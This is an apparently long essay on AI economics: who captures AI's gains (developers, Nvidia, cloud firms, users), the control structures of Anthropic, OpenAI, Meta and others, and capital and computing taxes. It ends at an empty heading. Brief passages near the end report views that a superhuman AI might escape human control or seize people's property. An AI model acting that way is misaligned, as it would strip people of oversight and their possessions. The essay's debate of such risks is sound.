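Nordhaus looked at what happened to profits when productivity rose. If rivals immediately copy an invention that cuts costs, prices fall as much as costs and profits don't change. If the innovator keeps part of the saving, prices fall less and profits rise. He estimated from data on American businesses outside farming that innovators kept about 7% of the saving at first, and that this advantage then shrank by about 20% a year.

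Suppose an invention saves society $100 a year forever. The innovator keeps $7 in the first year, $5.60 in the second and $4.48 in the third. At a discount rate of 9% a year, the whole saving is worth $1,111 today and the innovator's part is worth $24, or 2.2%. In general:

part kept = a × d / (d + s)

Here a is the fraction the innovator keeps in the first year, d is the discount rate, and s is the fraction of the advantage that disappears each year. The table uses the same 9% discount rate throughout.

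| Kept in the first year | Advantage lost each year | Kept over the life of the invention |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 20% | 2.2% |
| 30% | 80% | 3% |
| 30% | 20% | 9% |
| 30% | 5% | 19% |

An AI developer whose rivals match each new model within a year might be close to the second row, even if it charges high prices at launch, while a chipmaker that stayed ahead for decades might be close to the last row.

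Nordhaus's figure is also an average over all kinds of innovation, including small improvements that anyone could copy, so some innovators kept far more. And if AI created $5 trillion of value a year, even 2.2% of it would be $110 billion a year.

### What decides the split

In the contract example, customers got the whole $40 saving when every firm could buy the same AI and chips were plentiful. The same logic limits what an AI developer can charge. Suppose the best model does a job worth $100 to a company, and a model that anyone can download does it less well, so that the result is worth $80. If both cost $5 to run, the developer of the best model can charge at most $25. At that price the company keeps $75 of the value, the same as it would with the free model.

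The cost of training a model limits how many developers can compete. That cost is the same whether a thousand people use the model or a billion, so if competition pushed prices down to the cost of running the models, no developer would recover it. Suppose training costs each developer $10 billion a year, and customers pay a total of $35 billion a year more than the models cost to run. If developers split the market equally, three can make a profit, but four would all lose money. A developer can therefore have high margins on each sale and still earn little overall.

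Customers may also find it expensive to leave. If a company would have to spend $1 million to rebuild and retest its software for another model, its current supplier can charge up to $1 million more than a rival before losing the account. Anthropic's existing customers spent about nine times as much as a year earlier, judging by the retention figure in its stock-market filing, as reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). These customers are clearly staying, but perhaps because the product is good rather than because switching is hard.

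Value that AI developers lose to competition may go to suppliers of scarce inputs, including chips and skilled labor, instead of to users. In Jackson and Kanik's (2026) model, described in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, wages of workers who are essential for building AI grow faster than the economy, while wages of workers whom AI replaces fall. Anthropic earned roughly $14 million in revenue per employee and OpenAI $6.5 million, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, so either company could pay a great deal to keep a good researcher.

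### How fast is AI getting cheaper?

Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given score on a benchmark, a standard test for AI models, has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $13 today would cost $1 next year and about 8 cents the year after.

Other estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that prices fell 5- to 10-fold a year. An earlier Epoch AI study found declines of 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the score to be matched. The price of matching GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year.

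Better chips explain only a small part of this. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power per dollar of AI chips grew by about 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, which alone would divide costs by about 1.5 each year. The remaining factor of nearly nine has to come from more efficient models and software, or from sellers accepting lower margins.

Benchmarks may exaggerate how fast the price of useful work is falling. Developers can train a small model to do well on the kinds of questions in a benchmark, but it may still do worse than an older, larger model on an unusual legal case. Even a 5-fold yearly decline in price would be very fast, though.

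Competition from open-weight models helps explain why users get these savings. Anyone with the hardware can run such a model, so no developer can keep charging much for an ability that an open-weight model already has. The best open-weight models trail the leading models by some months. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* puts the lag at a year or less even for models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics card.

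The leading developers' models also have similar ratings. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives ratings from Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. In March 2026, Anthropic led with 1,503 points, and xAI, Google and OpenAI were all within 22 points of it. A 22-point lead means people prefer the higher-rated model's answer about 53% of the time. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, was 79 points behind Anthropic, which corresponds to about 61%.

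These votes are weaker evidence about long, difficult jobs, where a slightly better model may finish and a slightly worse one may fail. Stanford HAI also found that the gap between open-weight and other models reopened in 2025, after briefly closing the year before. Chinese developers, who make the best open-weight models, haven't taken much of the market. The top six Chinese firms together earn about $1 from AI for every $10 that OpenAI and Anthropic earn, according to Epoch AI. Still, Chinese developers can hold down prices without selling much, because customers know they have an alternative.

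### Can revenue grow while prices fall?

If the price of a task falls 13-fold, revenue grows only if use grows more than 13-fold. For example, a developer that sold 1,000 tasks at $13 each and then cut the price to $1 would have to sell more than 13,000 tasks to increase its revenue.

| Tasks sold | Price | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $13 | $13,000 |
| 10,000 | $1 | $10,000 |
| 13,000 | $1 | $13,000 |
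| 20,000 | $1 | $20,000 |

Users gain in all three later cases, but the developer's revenue rises only in the last. In that case, AI can be cheap for users while AI companies grow fast.

Anthropic's revenue grew about 12-fold in a year, from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If it had sold only models of the same quality, and their price had fallen 13-fold, its customers would have had to use about 160 times as much. Usage probably grew less than that, because many customers moved to newer models that cost more to run. *The Price of Progress* found that the cost of running the best models rose 3- to 18-fold a year, even as the price of any given ability fell, so the bills of customers who always want the newest model may never shrink.

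Price cuts have so far cost Anthropic little. Lower prices on new models and contract discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Greater use and other changes added about $6 billion, so total revenue still rose by $5.4 billion.

That may not last. Anthropic's revenue grew 144% in the second quarter but 47% in the third, and *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026) raises the possibility that demand for the company's products is nearing saturation. If use stopped growing fast enough to offset falling prices, revenue would shrink.

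### How much do users gain?

The economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimated in the Wall Street Journal in 2025 that generative AI had given American adults about $97 billion of consumer surplus in 2024. They asked people whether they would give up AI tools for a month in exchange for various sums of money. Users wanted $98 on average. Across about 82 million users, that comes to about $97 billion a year, which is more than seven times OpenAI's worldwide revenue in 2025.

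But people usually demand much more to give something up than they would pay to get it. Brynjolfsson and Collis used a similar method in a 2019 study with Felix Eggers and found that the median American would want about $17,500 a year to give up search engines. Few people could pay that much. The $98 a month is also for losing all AI tools at once. Someone who lost only one chatbot could switch to another, so the survey doesn't show that any single company could charge that much. Some of the $98 may also reflect help at work, which could end up as profit for an employer.

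The $97 billion is therefore a very rough figure, but even half that amount would exceed what consumers paid for AI. E-commerce offers a precedent for large gains to users from digital technology. Smith cites research by Dolfen and colleagues that found it benefited consumers substantially.

### Why the market could stay concentrated

Competing at the top has become more expensive even as using AI has become cheaper. GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train, according to the IMF's *The Macroeconomics of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which warned that such costs favor firms with the biggest budgets and datasets. Epoch AI finds that training costs grow 3.5-fold a year, a rate that would turn $100 million into $4.3 billion in three years. A one-gigawatt data center costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to run. In *AI Lets Novices Catch Up While the Biggest Gains Flow to Capital*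 (2026), Leigh worries that a handful of model providers could become toll roads for the whole economy.

Chips are still scarce, although the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. Demand still exceeds supply, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Power is scarce too, enough to raise some households' electricity bills, and a developer without a grid connection can't use its chips.

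Scarcity helps explain why an old H100 chip can rent for more than it did three years ago while AI gets cheaper. Patel attributes the higher rent to better models, which make an hour on the same chip more valuable. Suppose a chip rents for $2 an hour and a model running on it completes 10 tasks in that time, so each task costs 20 cents. A more efficient model then completes 200 of the same tasks in an hour, and growing demand raises the rent to $3. Each task now costs 1.5 cents, but the chip's owner earns 50% more. Users and the chip's owner both gain, but the model's developer may gain nothing.

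This reverses an older pattern. Trammell told Patel that one could describe Moore's law, the long fall in the price of computing, as people running out of valuable uses for computation. AI has supplied new uses, but if those also ran out, or if chipmakers caught up with demand, competition would push rents down and more of the gain would reach users.

Open-weight models don't remove this bottleneck, because a free model still needs chips. They may even help chipmakers, since cheaper models leave customers with more to spend on computing. Nvidia has agreed to buy Hugging Face, the main site where developers share open-weight models, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

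### The ties between cloud companies and developers

The companies that rent computing power to AI developers often own part of those developers and also compete with them. Microsoft owns about 26% of OpenAI, which has agreed to buy $250 billion of its cloud services, according to Myers West's *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record* to a Senate committee in 2026. OpenAI has also promised $300 billion to Oracle. Amazon and Google both own shares in Anthropic and supply it with computing power.

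Such a cloud company can profit from AI even if the developer loses money, because it collects rent from the developer and its shares in the developer gain value when investors expect the developer to grow. In the second quarter of 2026, Amazon raised the recorded value of its investments in private companies, which include Anthropic, by about $50.5 billion, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, which cites Amazon's filing.

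Some of the money also returns to the company that invested it. If a chipmaker invests $10 billion in a developer that spends it on the chipmaker's products, the chipmaker reports $10 billion in sales, even though no user has yet paid for anything. In 2025, Nvidia announced plans to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as OpenAI installed Nvidia's systems. Myers West argues that such deals depend on the future revenue of a few developers, and that one failure could spread through the industry.

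The ties can also help competition. Without investment from cloud companies, fewer developers could have afforded to challenge Google. Anthropic buys computing power from Google, Amazon and Microsoft, so it doesn't rely on a single supplier.

### Where the profits have gone so far

Most of the profit has gone to the companies that supply chips. Nvidia earned $65.3 billion in the three months to October 25, 2026, nearly four times Anthropic's total revenue over about the same period. The table combines company filings with OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025, which *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (capefearadvisors) cites from press reports.

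| Company and period | Revenue | Profit or loss | Per $100 of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, third fiscal quarter | $115.8 billion | $65.3 billion net profit | $56 |
| Anthropic, second quarter of 2026 | $11.6 billion | $1.0 billion operating profit | $8 |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | $0.6 billion operating loss | −$3 |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $13.1 billion | $20.9 billion operating loss | −$160 |

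Nvidia's gross margin was 74.8%, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). On average, products that sold for $100 cost about $25 to make, before research and other overheads. The company expects a margin of 71 to 72% next quarter, which would reduce gross profit by about $4 billion on its forecast revenue of $130 billion. Part of that may go to makers of memory chips, since memory rose from 52% of the component cost of AI chips in early 2024 to 63% in 2026. Nvidia also faces more competition from Google's own chips, whose manufacturer, Broadcom, doubled the computing power it shipped from the second quarter to the third.

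By Nordhaus's measure, innovators typically kept 7% of the gain from their innovations at first. Nvidia's quarterly profit is equivalent to $261 billion a year. If that were 7% of the gain from AI, the gain would be $3.7 trillion a year, more than a tenth of American GDP. A gain that large is hard to find in the economic data, so AI's suppliers are probably keeping much more than 7% of the value so far. But much of their profit comes from buyers who are betting on future gains, rather than from a share of present ones.

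Amazon's cloud revenue rose 39% in the third quarter and Google's rose 103%, according to the Chinese press article *AI红利究竟被谁吃了？* ("Who Has Eaten AI's Gains?", 字母榜, 2026). Yet over the previous 12 months, Amazon spent $42.4 billion more on operations and equipment than its business brought in. Amazon will spread the cost of the equipment over several years in its accounts, so this shortfall isn't an accounting loss. But Amazon could still lose money, depending on how much customers pay to use the equipment before it is obsolete.

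Anthropic's results show how a shortage of computing power can reduce an AI developer's profit. The company spent about $58 of every $100 in revenue on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, up from $48 in the second, based on figures from Sacra, a research firm. About half of that spending went on short-term contracts, which Anthropic says cost significantly more than its long-term ones. A $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations also contributed to the company's operating loss. Without that charge, it would have had an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

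To avoid the short-term prices, Anthropic has made commitments worth about $895 billion, mostly for computing over many years. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's pace. Under some of the contracts, it has to pay a minimum even if it doesn't use the computers. If AI prices collapsed, its suppliers would still collect money, and Anthropic's shareholders would bear much of the loss.

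### Are the companies that use AI gaining?

McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) found that only 37% of the companies surveyed reported any effect of AI on their operating profit, the same share as before. Slok's finding about profit margins outside the "Magnificent Seven" is consistent with this, and 字母榜 reports that he found no comparable rise in revenue per employee at those companies either.

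One explanation is that AI hasn't yet saved these companies much. Myers West told the Senate committee that Uber used up its 2026 AI budget in four months, and that its chief operating officer found the cost hard to justify because the spending wasn't producing useful features for customers. But the figures would look similar if AI worked well and competition forced companies to pass the savings on, as in the contract example. To tell these explanations apart, we would need to know whether prices have fallen in the industries that use AI most.

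The Japan Times' *Who gains in an AI-supercharged economy?* (2026) predicts that the biggest rewards will shift from the builders of AI to its users. Business users would need something their competitors can't buy, such as a trusted brand, private data or a license, to keep those rewards as profit. Otherwise their own customers would get most of the gain.

### Could one developer pull far ahead?

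The case for low prices depends on rivals continuing to catch up, and AI that does AI research could stop them from doing so. Anthropic disclosed in November 2026 that it may soon meet its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI".

Suppose a leader and a rival both improve by one point a month, and the rival is six points behind. If AI doubles only the leader's pace, the gap grows to 18 points after a year. If the rival gets the same speedup six months later, the gap stops growing at 12 points. The rival is still six months behind, but a six-month lag now means twice as large a gap in what the models can do.

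Rivals could keep up by doing research with models they had bought or downloaded, hiring people from the leader, and training on its models' answers. The leader would still need chips for experiments, and coming up with ideas faster wouldn't immediately produce more chips.

A developer with a large enough lead might stop selling its best model and use it to compete with its former customers. Like the only firm with AI in the contract example, it could then keep nearly all of the saving until someone else built an equally good model.

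## Who would control the companies that build advanced AI?

Whoever controls an AI developer decides whether to sell its best model, keep it for the company's own use or hold it back as too dangerous. Some shares can carry more votes than others, so the people in control can be a much smaller group than the owners.

This kind of arrangement has become common. In 2025, 41% of American companies that went public had more than one class of shares, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years, according to Jay Ritter, a finance professor cited in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Investors in such companies haven't obviously suffered. Ritter found that technology companies with several share classes beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in the first three years after going public, while those with one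 class trailed by 2.4 points. The share structure may not explain this difference, because the founders of the most promising companies are also the ones best able to insist on keeping control.

### Anthropic

Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of shares. The public can buy Class A shares, which carry one vote each. Class N shares give the same right to profits but no votes, and belong mainly to business partners such as Amazon and Google. The other three classes carry votes but no right to profits.

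The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of up to five trustees with no financial stake in the company, holds the single Class T share, which it uses to elect and remove four of the seven directors. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds the single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else, including the election of the other three directors. Employees other than the co-founders get Class E shares, which carry votes on only a few matters.

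The co-founders each own about 240 million ordinary shares, which together make up roughly 10% of the company. If each gives away 80% of those shares, as they have pledged, they will own about 2% of the company and still cast 50.1% of the votes. Issuing new shares doesn't reduce their share of the votes. The public's votes can decide a matter only if no majority of the founders agrees, because the special share's votes then split in the same proportions as the Class A votes.

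The trust could remove Dario Amodei indirectly, by electing directors who would dismiss him. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy. It is also unclear who would make the final decision about a dangerous model. In *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, said he had seen no explicit requirement that the board make that decision.

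*Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that the trustees choose their own successors and that the agreement governing the trust isn't public. Before the listing, a large enough majority of investors could dissolve the trust. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, called this a "kill switch" and thought it would stop the trustees from going too far. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes from the new filing that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them. If he is right, insiders rather than outside investors are now the main check on the trustees.

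The founders lose their special share once their joint company has had fewer than three of them for 90 days. The trust's share has no end date, so the trustees would then be the most powerful group. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, directors would serve staggered three-year terms from that point, making it harder for outsiders to take over the board quickly.

### OpenAI

OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, companies whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of OpenAI and appoints and removes all its directors. At the March 2026 valuation of $852 billion, the foundation's stake would be worth about $220 billion, so a large part of any gain would go to a charity rather than to private owners.

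The Foundation can also receive more shares if OpenAI reaches a certain valuation, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, Mowshowitz argued that a fair deal would have given the Foundation over half of the company. Sam Altman, the chief executive, reportedly took no shares.

Under OpenAI's agreement with California's attorney general, the Foundation's safety committee can stop the release of a model even if the model meets the company's own safety standards. Normally, though, Altman or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release. Most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so the same people have to judge when the mission should override the business.

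The best evidence of how such powers work in practice comes from November 2023, when OpenAI's board, which then answered to no investor, dismissed Altman. Nearly all of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within four days. Most of the directors who had voted him out then left the board.

Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, compare this with a fight at the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it agreed to independent directors who could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 the directors decided to end sales through the brand's Israeli licensee. A year later Unilever gave that licensee the permanent right to sell the ice cream there. Fried argues that in both cases, people appointed to guard a mission damaged it.

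The comparison with OpenAI depends on what its directors wanted. Fried believes they dismissed Altman out of concern for safety, while an independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust. Either way, the directors had the legal power to dismiss him but couldn't keep him from returning.

In *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026), Fried said that OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to loosen the 2025 terms if its structure made it hard to sell shares. *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026) reports that by June 2026 the company had filed confidentially for a stock-market listing but hadn't chosen a date.

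### Meta, Alphabet and Musk's companies

No trust or foundation oversees the founders of Meta and Alphabet. Mark Zuckerberg has less than 15% of Meta's shares but more than half of the votes, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. In 2019, a proposal to replace him as chairman failed even though about two-thirds of the votes cast by outside shareholders favored it, according to Business Insider's calculation.

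Alphabet, Google's parent, has three classes of shares, with ten votes, one vote and no votes per share. In 2025, Larry Page and Sergey Brin had just over half of the votes with about 12% of the shares. Neither runs the company day to day or has a majority alone, but if they vote together, they can replace the directors who oversee its executives.

SpaceX, which now includes xAI, gave Elon Musk shares with extra votes before it went public. Tesla has only one class of shares, so its investors could vote Musk's allies off the board. But in November 2025, they approved a pay plan that could raise his stake to about 25%, with more than three-quarters of the votes cast in favor. He had said he was uncomfortable developing AI at Tesla with less than that.

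Companies can also change which state's law applies to them. After a Delaware judge struck down an earlier pay package for Musk in 2024, Tesla moved its legal home to Texas. It then used a new Texas law to require that shareholders own at least 3% of its stock before suing directors on the company's behalf. Few investors other than Musk and the largest funds own that much.

| Company | Who receives the returns | Who has the most votes | Who can remove the chief executive | What could change the rules |
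|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Class A and N shareholders | Co-founders, except on four board seats | The board, mostly elected by the trust | Founders leaving, or founders and employees overruling the trust |
| OpenAI | The Foundation, Microsoft, staff and other investors | The Foundation, in choosing directors | The board, which the Foundation appoints | A new agreement with the attorneys general |
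| Meta | All shareholders | Zuckerberg | In practice, only Zuckerberg | Zuckerberg selling or converting his special shares |
| Alphabet | All shareholders | Page and Brin together | The board, which Page and Brin can replace | Page or Brin selling special shares |
| SpaceX | All shareholders | Musk | In practice, only Musk | Musk giving up his special shares |

### Chinese developers

China's government can override a founder without owning many shares. In November 2020, regulators stopped the stock-market listing of Ant Group, the payments company founded by Jack Ma, two days before trading was due to start. In 2023, Ant announced changes that cut Ma's share of the votes from over 50% to about 6%.

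The state also buys small stakes that come with special rights. In 2021, a state-backed fund bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and got one of its three board seats. DeepSeek looks much more like the private company of its founder, Liang Wenfeng, who owned about 84% of it in 2024. But Liang needs the government's permission to operate, as Ma did. So private owners can receive most of the returns from Chinese AI but have much less secure control than Zuckerberg has at Meta.

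### Can AI money buy political power?

People who control companies may gain influence over the government that is supposed to regulate and tax them. Paul Graham, who co-founded the startup investor Y Combinator, used to believe technology billionaires mostly wanted to improve their products. In remarks quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Dos Capital*, Graham writes that he has now seen some of them try to sway elections, buy pardons and take over news media, although he thinks this is still rare.

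Political spending is cheap for the very rich. Musk spent about $290 million on the 2024 elections, which is 0.03% of his current wealth. The same share of the median American family's wealth is about $70.

AI companies and their investors have also paid for political campaigns. Leading the Future, a group backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI president Greg Brockman, started in 2025 with more than $100 million to oppose candidates who favored strict AI laws. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who want stronger safeguards.

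The midterm elections of November 2026 suggest that this money has limited influence. Democrats won both houses of Congress, and Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* judged that the industry's campaign groups did poorly while groups favoring AI safety did well. It also found that AI was the deciding issue in few races, so the results are weak evidence about what would happen in an election where it was. Lobbying may work better than campaign advertising, because voters rarely follow the details of a bill.

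### What if a state no longer needs its people?

OpenAI's employees could reverse the board's decision in 2023 because the company was worth little without them. If AI systems did the research, a threat to resign would be much less effective. In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make a similar argument about whole countries. They start from the "resource curse", the tendency of some governments with large oil revenues to neglect their people.

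Suppose a government spends $180,000 on a child's schooling and later collects $400,000 in taxes from her wages. Even a ruler who cared only about money would pay for her schooling. If machines took over all the work she could have done, a ruler who collected taxes from a few AI companies could stop paying for it without losing revenue. In the United States, individual income taxes and payroll taxes supply more than four-fifths of federal revenue, so the government now has a strong financial interest in people having jobs.

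Kulveit, Douglas, Ammann and colleagues (2025) extend the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*. States also depend on people as soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse orders, and companies depend on them as workers and customers. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this dependence helps keep institutions responsive to people, and that replacing people with AI would weaken it even if nobody staged a coup. Companies could then use their wealth to change the laws, which could make it easier to replace more people. In the paper's account, the elite may eventually lose control too, because competition would push owners and officials to leave more and more decisions to AI.

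The evidence is mixed on whether oil wealth hinders democracy. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that it tends to. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo studied a much longer period and found in 2011 that dependence on oil and minerals didn't generally make countries more authoritarian. Ross and Jørgen Andersen replied in 2014 that the harm appeared only after the 1970s, when many governments took over their oil industries and began collecting most of the revenue themselves. If they are right, it matters a good deal whether AI profits go to the state or to private companies that the state has to tax.

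Norway is the best-known exception. It was already a stable democracy with capable public institutions when companies found large oil fields there in 1969, and it has taxed oil profits heavily and saved much of the money for its citizens. Drago and Laine cite Norway as a reason to strengthen institutions before AI becomes powerful. But most Norwegians still work outside the oil industry, and the state still needs their work and their taxes. Norway therefore shows that a democracy can cope with a huge windfall, but not that it could cope if its people's work had no economic value.

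The Gulf monarchies are a closer comparison in one respect, because Qatar and the United Arab Emirates give their citizens generous benefits but little say in government. They share much less with foreign workers, who make up most of the population. A state made rich by AI might likewise pay people enough to live well while a few families or officials kept the power to stop the payments.

Democracies already support many people whose work they don't need. Retired people get large pensions and vote in large numbers. But they also have powerful allies in younger workers, who expect to retire too and usually have parents who depend on the system. It is hard to know how well that support would last if nearly everyone were in a pensioner's position and the money came from a few companies.

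### Would today's property rights survive?

Trammell and Patel's forecast assumes that today's property law would survive, which Ben Thompson doubts in Stratechery. He thinks it more realistic that AI would escape human control. If people did keep control and machines produced abundance, he expects that people's ideas about property would change considerably.

Others doubt that a superhuman AI would respect human ownership. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, compares asserting a legal claim on such a system to waving a crayon-written ownership note at the sea. Guive Assadi has suggested letting AI systems own property so that they have a stake in the legal system. Mowshowitz warns that AI systems with such rights might agree to respect each other's property but take what people still had. He points out that rich groups without political power have often lost their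 property.

Patel replies that the argument about inequality applies only if human property rights hold. Mowshowitz agrees that the conclusion follows if they do, so the two disagree mostly about whether that premise is plausible.

History gives some support to both sides. Britain's great landowners kept their estates through the Industrial Revolution. Japan's landlords lost most of theirs after 1945, when the government, under American occupation, made them sell at prices that inflation soon made almost worthless. They lost their land because of military defeat and occupation, not new technology. These cases give some reason to expect property law to survive new machines as long as the state enforcing it survives, but no earlier machine could have replaced the police and the courts.

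Mowshowitz also argues that if voters kept real control while inequality became extreme, they would tax the largest fortunes heavily or confiscate them. Trammell and Patel's forecast therefore holds only if the state is strong enough to protect enormous fortunes but unwilling or unable to tax them much. The United States was such a state for decades, protecting the fortunes of Rockefeller and Carnegie before it introduced a permanent income tax in 1913.

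If property rights did break down, control of AI companies would matter more than ownership. A pension fund with a million Class A shares has a claim that a court can enforce, but it can't give orders to a model or shut down a data center. If courts lost their authority over AI companies, the fund's shares could become worthless, but the people able to direct the machines would still have them.

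## Which policies could spread the gains, and what limits them?

A state strong enough to protect enormous fortunes could also tax them. Trammell and Patel think taxing them would be easier under full automation than it is today, at least while democracy lasts. Governments now let people keep much of what they earn partly to encourage them to work hard and start companies, and that incentive would be unnecessary if machines did all the work. Many voters also see inherited wealth as less deserved than pay.

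### A global tax on capital

Trammell and Patel propose that all countries tax capital together, at higher rates for larger fortunes. They accept that this would slow growth, and would slow it more under full automation than it would today. Growth in rich countries now comes mainly from better technology, so a country that saves less becomes somewhat poorer but can keep growing at about the same rate. Under full automation, growth would come from reinvesting the returns on capital, so less saving would mean slower growth for as long as the tax lasted.

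Suppose capital earns 10% a year and its owners reinvest everything, so the economy also grows by 10% a year. The government then takes a fifth of the return and gives it to people who own no capital, who spend it all. Growth falls to 8%. After 30 years the economy is about 10 times its original size instead of 17 times, but people without capital get a fifth of all income instead of none.

A flat tax on consumption, with the revenue shared equally, would avoid the slowdown because it raises the cost of spending by the same percentage now or later. But the biggest savers would still come to own nearly everything. Trammell and Patel want to spread ownership as well as income, because owning the machines brings power.

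They would tax large inheritances most heavily, subsidize small ones, and perhaps give every baby some capital. They cite research that found about half of what people leave behind is money they would have spent if they had lived longer. Taxing that money shouldn't discourage saving much.

### Who would end up paying?

Albrecht replies that workers would end up paying much of a tax on capital. If the tax pushes the return below what investors require, they spend their money instead of investing it, and the stock of machines shrinks until the remaining ones earn the required return after tax. Workers then have fewer machines to work with, so their wages fall.

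Suppose output is $100 per worker, wages are $60, and the government takes 25% of capital's income. Each machine then has to earn a third more before tax to give investors the same return after tax. The table shows the long-run outcome for different elasticities of substitution between capital and labor.

| | No tax | 25% tax, elasticity of 1 | 25% tax, elasticity of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output per worker | $100 | $83 | $73 |
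| Wage | $60 | $50 | $51 |
| Tax raised per worker | $0 | $8 | $6 |
| Wage plus tax revenue | $60 | $58 | $57 |

Workers end up with less than $60 even if they get all the revenue. With the higher elasticity, firms give up more of their machines, so the tax raises less. Albrecht therefore sees a contradiction in Trammell and Patel's argument. In his view, the same conditions that would make capital's share of income soar would also make taxing capital least useful to workers.

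This objection is serious for the decades in which most people still live on wages. It weakens as labor's share of income approaches zero, because there are then hardly any wages for the tax to reduce, and people without capital gain from almost any transfer.

The argument also depends on investors earning only what they need to keep investing, but much of the profit from AI so far looks like economic rent, meaning profit above that level. Taxing part of that rent would give a chipmaker no reason to make fewer chips. Such a tax is hard to write, though, because tax authorities can't easily tell rent from a reward for taking risks.

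### Is zero the right rate in the long run?

Albrecht's reasoning is close to a famous result from the mid-1980s. Christophe Chamley and Kenneth Judd separately showed that, in their models, a government should eventually stop taxing income from capital. In Judd's model, this holds even if the government cares only about workers who own nothing.

Compounding is a large part of the reason. At 5% a year, $1 grows to about $11.50 in 50 years. A 30% tax on the return leaves 3.5% a year, and the $1 grows to about $5.60. The tax takes about half of what the saver could have spent, and a larger share the longer she waits.

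In 2020, Ludwig Straub and Iván Werning re-examined the models and found that the zero-tax conclusion often doesn't follow. In Judd's model, the best long-run tax is well above zero if people are not very willing to delay spending for a higher return. If they are more willing, the best tax falls to zero, but it may take centuries to get there. The models also assume that families plan perfectly for all their descendants, which is hard to reconcile with how much wealth people leave behind by accident. The theory is a good reason to worry about high taxes on saving, but a weak reason to exempt capital altogether.

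### Moving capital abroad

A worldwide tax on capital would leave investors with nowhere to move their money to avoid it, although they could still save less. Without a worldwide agreement, investors could move their capital to places with lower taxes, and full automation would make this easier. Companies now need to be near skilled workers, but robot factories could operate almost anywhere, perhaps even in international waters or space.

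Higher returns would also make capital move to low-tax countries faster. Suppose an investor has $100 of capital in each of two countries, and one of them raises its tax. She leaves her existing machines where they are but invests all her returns in the country with the lower tax. At a return of 5% a year, it takes more than eight years before that country has twice as much of her capital as the other. At 100%, it has three times as much after one year.

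Governments can put pressure on today's tax havens because most of them have small economies. Trammell and Patel fear that in an automated world, a haven could attract so much capital that its economy would outgrow those of the countries trying to punish it. Recent experience isn't encouraging either. More than 130 countries agreed in 2021 on a 15% minimum tax on large companies' profits, but the United States later won its multinationals an exemption from the main parts of the deal.

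Land can't move, and taxing it doesn't reduce the supply. But natural resources earn only about 5% of global income, so even a 100% tax on those earnings couldn't raise more than that.

### Taxing computing

Governments could instead tax AI services or the computing power behind them. OpenAI proposed taxes on automated labor in an April 2026 policy paper, according to The Next Web (2026). In 2025, Dario Amodei suggested that AI developers might pay the government about 3% of their revenue. At Anthropic's third-quarter revenue pace, the company would owe $2 billion a year, or about $6 for each US resident.

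Who bears such a tax depends on what is scarce. In the earlier contract example, AI cuts the cost of a contract from $100 to $60. If competition has brought the price down to $60, a $10 tax on each AI-drafted contract raises the price to $70, and customers pay the tax. If scarce chips have kept the price at $100, the tax comes out of the chip owners' $40 of rent, and customers pay nothing extra. A tax on computing would therefore spread the gains better during a chip shortage than after it.

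The usual objection to a robot tax is that it makes companies use less of a productive tool. In *Should Robots Be Taxed?*, João Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles found that such a tax could make sense while workers too old to change occupations were still in the labor force. After that, the best rate in their model was zero.

### California's billionaire tax

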